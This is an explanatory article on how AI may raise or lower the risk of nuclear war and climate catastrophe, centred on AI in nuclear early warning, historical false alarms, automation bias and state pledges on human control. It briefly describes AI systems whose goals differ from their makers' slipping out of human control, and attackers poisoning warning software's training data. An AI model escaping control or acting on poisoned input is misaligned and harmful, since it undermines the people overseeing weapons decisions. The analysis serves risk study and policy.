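# How AI Could Raise or Lower the Risks of Nuclear War and Climate Catastrophe

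## Three catastrophic risks and how one can change another

Researchers who study what could kill a large part of humanity often name nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). They usually study these dangers one at a time, but the dangers are connected. Militaries use AI in some of the systems that support their nuclear forces. The data centres that run AI use electricity that is still generated partly from coal and gas. The United States and China, which compete hardest over AI, both have nuclear weapons. Changes in AI can therefore make nuclear war or extreme climate change more or less likely.

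Writers disagree on how many deaths make a catastrophe. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the political and social order worldwide. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe, which is worse, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and any collapse from which people never recover. Ord uses the term *risk factor* for something that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being the catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might do no lasting damage to the species but gives both sides reasons to build and use terrible weapons while it lasts.

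### How nuclear deterrence works

Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

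Deterrence means that a state does not attack because it expects ruinous retaliation. This works only if the weapons needed to retaliate survive the attack. In his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (2013), edited by Colby and Gerson, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls that an American government committee recognized this only in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, when it found that US forces could not count on surviving a Soviet strike. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is called *second-strike capability*.

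If neither side's weapons can survive a first strike, whoever fires first may destroy the other's on the ground, and both governments know this. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace then has a reason to fire, because it fears that the other is about to. Putting the weapons in submarines or hardened silos removes most of that reason. *Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Michael Gerson warns in the same volume that the term has never had one agreed definition, but this narrow sense matters most for AI. Stability depends on both sides' weapons being hard to destroy. When senators asked Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, why he was pleased that Soviet weapons were becoming harder to destroy, he answered that Moscow would think of attacking only if it believed its own forces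 were vulnerable.

Missiles in silos remain the weak point because the other side knows where they are. Kristensen and Korda point out that one incoming missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders may feel that they must use these weapons or lose them. One answer is *launch on warning*, which means firing the missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. The National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified government records, traces six decades of argument about this option in Washington. Harold Brown, later defence secretary, thought in 1970 that it would make a Soviet strike on American silos risky and unattractive. William Odom, a White House aide, objected in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would in any case hit empty Soviet silos. The lasting objection is the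 risk of false alarms, which both countries have had. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president criticised the posture, but neither changed it. Russia appears to have a similar posture, and China is developing one.

*Early warning* comes from the satellites, radars and analysts that detect a missile attack and tell leaders about it. It is part of *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, some estimates put the number of separate systems in US NC3 at 250. Infrared satellites detect the launch, and radars track the missiles in flight. Analysts want data from both before they call something an attack, because two sensors that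 rely on different physics are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

A companion briefing from the Congressional Research Service describes the next steps, which involve people. Military leaders join the president in an emergency conference, give their assessment and explain the options. The president chooses among prepared war plans, proves his identity with a personal code, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. He does not need anyone's agreement to give the order. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Detection, communication and launch use some of that time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

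The president can also wait, because submarines would probably survive an attack on American soil, so launch on warning is optional. Defenders of the posture rely on this argument, while critics doubt that anyone would choose to wait with warheads apparently on the way. The United States has also promised to keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a machine cannot act until a person approves. How much protection that gives depends on what the person is told in the ten minutes available to decide, and by whom.

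A nuclear war could begin with a surprise attack, or it could grow out of a conventional war through *escalation*, an increase in the violence or threats of a conflict.

### What a climate catastrophe would be

Expected warming is the temperature rise given the most likely path of emissions and the best estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. It does a lot of harm through heat, floods and lost harvests. A climate catastrophe is a less likely and more severe outcome in which warming, or the hunger and political breakdown that follow it, kills millions of people across several regions. It could happen if emissions stay high for longer than most forecasters assume, or if the climate proves more sensitive than the best estimate.

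Warming might also cross *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state largely on its own and does not simply shift back when the temperature falls again. For example, as the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower and warmer air, which melts it faster. Even after crossing its tipping point, an ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt away. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, so an extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds a small amount to expected warming and a small, uncertain amount to the chance of crossing one.

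AI's direct contribution to carbon dioxide emissions is the electricity its data centres use, in *terawatt-hours* (one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours), multiplied by that electricity's *carbon intensity*, the carbon dioxide released for each unit generated. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, one terawatt-hour produces 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. More efficient chips lower the total by less than engineers might hope because of the *rebound effect*, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper or more efficient, cancelling part of the saving.

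*Solar geoengineering* and *nuclear winter* connect the climate to the other dangers. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight away, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop loss that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war.

### The risks from AI, and where the technology stands

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI by their cause. People may misuse it on purpose, for instance to design a pathogen. Organisations may have accidents with it, as they have had with reactors and spacecraft. Competition may push companies and states to deploy systems they know to be unsafe. And people may lose control of systems that are more capable than they are and whose goals differ from what their makers intended. For nuclear risk, the category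 of accidents should be broader than the paper makes it, because a system can be wrong and the person who checks it may not notice. People tend to accept a machine's output too readily and to miss what it has not flagged, which is called *automation bias*.

The leading systems at the end of 2026 are *large language models*, AI systems trained on text that answer questions, write and reason in words. They also work as agents, using software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and can often complete a job that would take a skilled programmer a day. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI, though the methods for making it act as its developers intend are still imperfect. Secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing exactly how nuclear forces use AI, but its role there seems much narrower. Kristensen and Korda say that AI now contributes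 to many NC3 systems, but that it is generally assumed to help mainly with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not with targeting, launch authority or advice in a crisis.

### Five ways one risk can act on another

One danger can *trigger* another by causing the event that starts it. For example, software in a warning centre could wrongly identify a harmless rocket as an attack, and a president with eight minutes left to respond might believe the warning.

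AI can *amplify* a danger that would exist anyway. Data centres that run on gas add carbon dioxide to an atmosphere that cars, steelworks and farms are already warming. Without AI, the climate problem would be slightly smaller.

Someone can use one danger as an *instrument* to bring about another. For example, attackers might send autonomous drones against a solar geoengineering programme. If the programme stopped, the warming it had been holding back would return quickly.

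Two dangers can also *share a cause* without either affecting the other. Hostility between the United States and China could lead AI developers in both countries to skimp on safety testing, and it could separately make a war over Taiwan more likely. An observer who saw AI risk and nuclear risk rise together might blame the AI for both. To check, one can ask whether the danger of war would be just as high without the AI. If so, the link is a shared cause, and rules for AI developers will not reduce that danger.

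Finally, AI can *reduce* a danger. Better forecasts of wind and sunshine let grid operators keep fewer gas plants running in reserve.

One use of AI can fall into more than one of these categories. Software that helps analysts recognise false alarms reduces the risk of nuclear war when it works, but might trigger a war when it fails. Whether such software is a good idea depends on how often each happens, which nobody can tell from a description of the mechanism.

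### Two maps of the links

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the broadest attempt to draw these connections in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They argue that existing AI systems can add to existential risk by making older dangers worse, even without human-level intelligence. They examine how AI affects the balance of power among states, companies and citizens, and the information people receive. Their diagram has arrows from AI, through these two effects, to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other disasters.

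In this account, AI raises the risk of nuclear war by worsening relations between states. Rivalry over AI becomes an arms race, and if that race gets out of hand and turns military, a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. AI-assisted hacking adds to the risk only by worsening those relations. An arms race would also divert money and attention from every other danger, including climate change.

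AI can contribute to climate catastrophe in two ways. Recommendation algorithms on social media promote misleading claims, which keeps voters and politicians from agreeing on what to do, and computing uses energy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training a single language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so this is less than a hundred-millionth of the annual total. They also cite a figure of 3 to 3.6 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020, but it covers the whole technology industry and doesn't separate out AI's share. These figures show that AI adds to emissions, but they are little help in estimating how much.

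Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen try a rough ranking by counting the arrows in their diagram. Tension between states is linked to five of their six sources of risk and AI surveillance to only one, so they suggest that researchers look at the tension first. They rightly call such deductions speculative, since one strong link can outweigh five weak ones. They also chose to leave out almost all the benefits of AI, so the diagram can't show whether AI makes nuclear war or climate catastrophe more likely on balance.

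In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) examine a narrower topic in more detail. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years at most, and they ask whether military AI could cause one.

Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons probably could not cause a catastrophe on their own, at least in the near term. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had calculated that small lethal drones at $100 each, half of which reach their target, could inflict 100,000 casualties for $40 million, including delivery, which doubles the cost. At that rate, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, which a large state could afford. Maas and colleagues doubt that enough drones would be available. They cite a 2019 forecast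 that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade, compared with some five million consumer drones sold in 2020 alone. They accept that a determined state could build far more, and the forecast predates the mass use of cheap attack drones in Ukraine, so this part of their argument now looks weak. Their stronger argument is that states that want to kill on this scale already have nuclear weapons. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries.

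So they find the greater danger where AI meets nuclear weapons, and they describe six ways for it to arise:

- AI that authorises launches or draws up target lists
- AI that speeds up a conflict until leaders have too little time to think
- AI in systems around NC3, such as power grids
- AI-made disinformation that reaches decision-makers
- AI-assisted cyberattacks on NC3
- AI in the wider military, for example in naval drones that track missile submarines

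Few states seem to want machines that can launch nuclear weapons on their own. If that remains true, most of the danger will come from bad information, haste and fear. For example, a government that believes its rival's AI can find its submarines may act out of fear even if the system doesn't work.

Maas and colleagues also distinguish four ways a war could turn nuclear, using a scheme from the political scientist James Johnson. Escalation is intentional when a state strikes because it expects to gain, and inadvertent when leaders act on incorrect information. It is catalytic when a third party provokes the war, perhaps by hacking one side's command system. It is accidental when some combination of human and technical failures leads to a launch without a deliberate and properly informed decision. These distinctions matter for prevention because a more accurate sensor guards against inadvertent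 war but may encourage an intentional one by exposing the other side's missiles.

Neither work measures how strong any of its links is. Part of the difficulty, according to Maas and colleagues, is that no all-out nuclear war has ever happened, so estimates of its likelihood rely on past close calls and expert judgement even before AI's effect is considered. Chin traces step-by-step pathways from data centres to environmental harm and from an AI race to war, but he assigns no probabilities either. He also doesn't specify what would start the war, since almost any incident could. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would like to see numbers added to their diagram, though they expect the attempt to be speculative too.

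## AI in nuclear early warning

Computers have helped the United States watch for nuclear attack since the late 1950s. The first such network matched radar tracks to incoming bombers and directed fighters towards them, according to a 2023 survey of AI in nuclear operations by CNA, an American defence research organisation. Missiles then cut the warning time from hours to minutes, which led to more automation. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules, would take automation further. Its effect on the risk of a mistaken launch depends on where in the warning process it is used.

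### From detection to the president

The fullest public description of the American process is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). The equipment has changed since, but *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes much the same sequence today.

Early warning begins with infrared satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that each older American satellite swept a line of about 6,000 detectors across the Earth every ten seconds. It filtered out the slowly changing background on board and sent about half a per cent of the data to the ground, where computers compared it with the heat signatures of earlier launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a launch. A system that ignored every doubtful signal would eventually ignore a real missile, so the engineers made the system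 sensitive and left people to deal with the false detections.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the satellites' warning of a missile from Russia at 25 to 30 minutes. The northern radars gave about 15 minutes when the Pentagon built them, because they can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. Waiting for radar to confirm the satellites' report therefore uses up roughly half the flight. The radars of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast.

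People then decide what the signals mean, in up to three conference calls. The first connects the duty officers at four command posts, including the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado that runs the warning centre. If the threat might be real, a second call brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who can order bombers to get ready to escape. The third brings in the president. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about detections that might have been threats to North America. Four alarms led to a second call, but no alarm had ever led to the third.

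Officers and the president must judge warnings of an attack quickly. According to the Pentagon, officers took between two and six minutes to dismiss the American false alarms described below. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that after the officers' assessment, the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

Much less is public about Russia's process. Podvig (2025) reconstructs it in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, largely from memoirs and interviews. The system classifies alarms by size, for example as a single target or a massive launch, and may send the most serious ones to the General Staff before any officer has evaluated them. The duty officer there sets up a call that probably includes the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. At this point, Soviet leaders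 could activate the links that carry a launch order, but they expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the order. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about incoming missiles. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

### What is automated now

In *False Missile Alerts*, a memo to President Carter, Defence Secretary Brown (1980) called a semi-automated system necessary because missiles arrive so fast. Warning systems are still semi-automated. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators validate the result. Nuclear planners have preferred rule-based software because the same input always produces the same output, so engineers can check how it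 reached a result.

Experts disagree about whether nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems already use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists, says that AI already combines data for early warning. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. The workshop counted rule-based programs as "classic" AI, and said only that the United States was probably exploring machine learning.

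There are a few documented American projects. NORAD's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024. The software was meant to weed out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would find connections between satellite, radar and intelligence data. None of this proves that a trained classifier now helps to judge whether the United States is under nuclear attack. Systems in that role need formal certification that they will work exactly as intended, and Hays notes that the Pentagon is deploying new satellite networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify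 them.

CNA documents Russia's decades of automation in early warning and its military's recent work on AI for the same purpose. It infers from the aims of that work that Russia will use AI to combine sensor data faster. China's military writers are enthusiastic about AI in general, but authoritative Chinese sources contain very little about its use in nuclear operations. CNA concludes that Beijing will at least consider a wide range of uses, citing that enthusiasm and China's wish not to fall behind the United States.

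### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Attack-simulation software that NORAD used to test its computers had got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

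The real satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some of the sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the direct data did not match what NORAD was sending. In a report attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown told Carter that the officers had dismissed the attack in under six minutes and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Other accounts are less reassuring. Forden and colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, and according to a later National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. In Robert Gates's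 retelling, Brzezinski was one minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that the other warning systems showed nothing.

Brown assured Carter that this particular mistake could not happen again, but seven months later there was a different one. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers disbelieved the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later NORAD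 ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again.

On the night of 26 September 1983, when relations with Washington were very tense, Soviet satellites falsely detected several missile launches from the United States. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds set off the detectors. Soviet engineers had tried to prevent this by placing the satellites so that they viewed the missile fields edge-on, with rising missiles visible against the black of space. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported the alert as false.

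Many accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, which is probably too strong a claim. Podvig agrees that such an alarm could have started the chain of decisions leading to retaliation, but several people above Petrov would also have had to believe it, and Soviet procedure was to wait for explosions.

A better classifier could have helped in 1983, because the satellites had registered something harmless as a missile. It would have made no difference in the two American cases, where the satellites and radars gave correct readings and the errors arose in the computers behind them. Software that detects faulty equipment might have helped in those cases. Agahi suggests using AI to spot the unusual readings that a broken sensor produces. In 1980, though, NORAD achieved much of its improvement through simple measures. It stopped sending test messages that looked like attack reports, and it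 installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it could not see before.

### How much an alarm should be believed

Some invented numbers show what a lower rate of false alarms is worth. Suppose that on any given day the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without one it gives a false alarm with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Bayes' rule, which combines the chance of an event with the reliability of the evidence for it, gives the probability that an alarm is real:

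P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

An early-warning system can be very accurate by most standards and still give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. If attacks came on 100 of ten million days, for example, a system might detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms on the other days. Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

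If machine learning cut false alarms to a tenth, there would be 99 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about half of all alarms would be real. The danger also depends on how often people accept a false alarm and act on it.

| In ten million days | Old software | Better software, same caution | Better software, more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 50% | 50% |
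| Share of false alarms people accept | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| False alarms people act on | 10 | 1 | 20 |

If an AI system cuts false alarms to a tenth of their former number, but people believe 20 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, the risk of acting on a false alarm doubles. The risk would be unchanged if people believed 10 per cent.

Officers could reasonably trust the new software somewhat more, since its alarms are more reliable. Suppose they believed alarms exactly as often as the alarms were true, 9 per cent of the time with the old software and 50 per cent with the new. They would accept about 90 false alarms under the old system and 50 under the new one. Even with this reasonable level of trust, a tenfold cut in false alarms would reduce the number officers believed by less than half.

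A second sensor helps more. Suppose a radar also detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 in 100 of the satellites' false alarms. With the old software, about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones would pass both checks, so a confirmed alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. This works only if the two sensors err independently. A program that merges their data before anyone sees it could introduce the same error into both. The officers of 1979 and 1980 caught the mistakes because they could look at sensor data that had not passed through the faulty machine, and any AI system that combines sources should let its operators do the same.

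The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the original system's alarms are real about 91 per cent of the time. Officers who overestimate the danger of war will therefore overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had happened during serious tension with Moscow.

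### Do people trust machines too much?

The figure of 20 per cent is invented, but experiments have found large effects of this kind. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments. When the computer failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments showed it was wrong.

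In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

None of these people were warning officers. Officers train for the job and know the consequences of a mistake, which could make them more careful. But they would have only minutes, and Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst under time pressure and extreme stress. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing such systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Until someone publishes results from such tests, nobody outside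 government can say which side of the break-even point real officers would fall on.

People overruled the machines in each of these false alarms, which is mildly encouraging, but the machines were known to be unreliable. In 1980 NORAD staff said that equipment faults produced false information two or three times a year, so officers had practice in doubting it. Software that erred once in thirty years would give them almost no such practice. A related worry, raised at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, is that people who rely on machines gradually lose the skills they need to work without them.

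Rules can also make people defer to a machine. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack, whether or not he believed it. After that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting them.

### Why there is so little to learn from

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack because none has ever happened. Developers have recordings of test launches, which the Soviet Union carried out dozens of times a year. These show what a missile looks like when it takes off, but they provide much less information about a real attack, in which hundreds of missiles might fly at once, after days of fighting, with some of the sensors already destroyed. CNA points out more generally that crises and wars are rare and differ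 from each other, so most available data come from peacetime.

The rarity of attacks also makes it hard to train a program to detect them. If the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, a program that always reports "no attack" is right 99.999 per cent of the time but would miss every attack. Developers can correct for this by adding simulated attacks to the training data, but the program then learns to detect what its designers think an attack would look like. The false attack of 1979 was a simulation of this kind, and a classifier trained on similar scenarios might have identified it as a real attack with high confidence.

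Engineers would also find it very hard to show that a system is good enough. To be 95 per cent sure that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, they would need about 30,000 days of operation without one, or 82 years. For the improved system in the example, they would need more than 800 years. They can test a system on old recordings, but the supply is limited and the sensors that made them may no longer be in service. A detection rate of 99 per cent is even harder to verify, because engineers can test it only on simulated attacks.

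A false alarm can come with a high confidence score. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" on 3 October 1979 that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

Sometimes a harmless object matches an attack on every feature an early-warning system measures. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine missile. The rocket's last stage resembled a Trident's second stage in speed and height, a burnt-out stage trailed behind it at about the right distance, and the rocket shed its nose cone at about the right height. Its path also crossed the route that American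 missiles would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion on that route could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. A classifier trained on real Tridents would probably have mistaken the rocket for a missile, as the radar system did. Western analysts believe that Russia's satellites reassured its leaders by showing that no missiles were leaving their silos in the United States.

An enemy can produce such resemblances on purpose. Attackers have good reason to make their attack look like something the defender's software has never seen. Hays warns that they could also add false examples to the software's training data or feed it false signals. Someone trying to start a war between two other countries could use the same methods to make a harmless event look like an attack. False alarms can also happen without an enemy. In CNA's example, several warning sensors go silent because of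 a technical fault, and the software reports a probable attack.

### Would AI give leaders more time?

The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could make leaders better informed and less rushed. Forden and colleagues say that the most important use of the American satellites has been to assure policymakers that nobody has launched anything. When they wrote, Russia's satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day, which they thought made a mistaken launch more likely. Software that lets a country use more satellites, including cheaper and less precise ones, would help close such gaps.

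Hays argues that clearer warning data would leave time for longer discussions among more people. The possible gain is limited because AI cannot lengthen a missile's flight time. If software saved two of the six minutes that officers spent on the alarm of 1979, a president with eight minutes to decide would have ten. The extra time would help if the president used it to think, but participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that fast analysis would instead encourage fast decisions. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which could mean either more time to think or faster decisions.

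The workshop also pointed out that governments can gain time without AI. The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating gave leaders more time to decide than any improvement in software could, though it required forces that could survive a first strike and leaders willing to wait through one.

Jaganath Sankaran, whose proposal CNA cites, would give AI the narrower role of making the case, when everyone fears an attack, that no launch is happening. Such a program could only cast doubt on existing alarms, so it would add no false ones. But it might cause leaders to dismiss a real attack. For a country whose submarines would survive to retaliate, that mistake would mean losing the chance to fire its land-based missiles before they were hit, whereas acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

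## Who can order a launch: human control and automated retaliation

In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, machines reported an attack, but only a person could order a launch. A government could automate that step too. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in charge, although the promises cover less than they seem to. The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision, with a system that could pass launch authority to a lower-level official if the country's leaders seemed to be dead.

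### What governments have promised

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the main official statements. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

| Date | Who | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | To "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
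| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 2024 | US Congress | AI must not weaken the rule that carrying out the president's decisions takes "positive human actions" |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 | United States | To keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

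France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise because it covers "informing" a decision, which includes collecting warning data and preparing the advice a president receives. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. Congress's wording in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 protects the human steps that carry out the president's order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists Section 1638 among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but the words Kimball quotes from it are a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban.

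The main change in 2026 came from Russia. In January, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reported that Russia had made no pledge like those of the United States, China, Britain and France. In May, the Russian government included a pledge that humans would keep a decisive role in its report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and called the approach "an immutable constant". A decisive role is vaguer than control, and one official in a bunker with the final say might satisfy it. The American report to the same conference shows that the Trump administration has retained the US commitment to keep a human in the loop. The conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

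Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. They did so in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The non-binding resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

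No nuclear-armed state voted for the text. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The three Western powers objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for NC3, and China gave similar reasons. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run their systems. The demand's scope may also have put governments off, since control over a whole command system is a much larger commitment than control over one decision.

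The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia opposed it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution led to informal talks in Geneva, which Kimball calls inconclusive.

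A year later the two camps were no closer to agreement. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

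### What the promises leave open

Suppose software merges the satellite and radar data, reports that an attack is probable and draws up three possible responses. The president picks one, and officers carry it out. Biden and Xi's agreement permits this, and so does Section 1638. Whether it breaks the broader promise about "informing" decisions depends on what counts as human involvement, since even an officer who only read the software's summary aloud to the president was involved in some sense.

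The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions promises of human control because it is unclear what meaningful control would be when leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or when events move so fast that they need AI to keep up. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because a person who nearly always agrees with the machine adds little protection. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, concludes that stopping AI from seizing control of the weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) finds that none of the main diplomatic initiatives deals adequately with software that advises commanders.

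How far such software has spread is hard to tell. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help to analyse huge amounts of data. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, though work on protecting NC3 from hackers continues. These accounts could both be right if most of the AI at Strategic Command analyses information and little of it is in the command system itself. In that case, AI is spreading mainly in areas that the narrower promises do not cover.

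The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons. Satellites can count silos, but they can't show whether a computer or a general makes the decision inside a command post. Inspectors would have to read some of the most secret software a state owns, and its operators could replace that software after the visit. Kimball (2026) points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that there are also no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. A later government can also drop a national policy on human control.

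The promises do rule out a machine that launches on its own. AI Frontiers doubts that governments would want one anyway, because an enemy might manipulate its input data and because there is no data from a real nuclear war to train it on. The Soviet Union, however, once had a reason to build something close to it.

### Perimeter and the case for a dead hand

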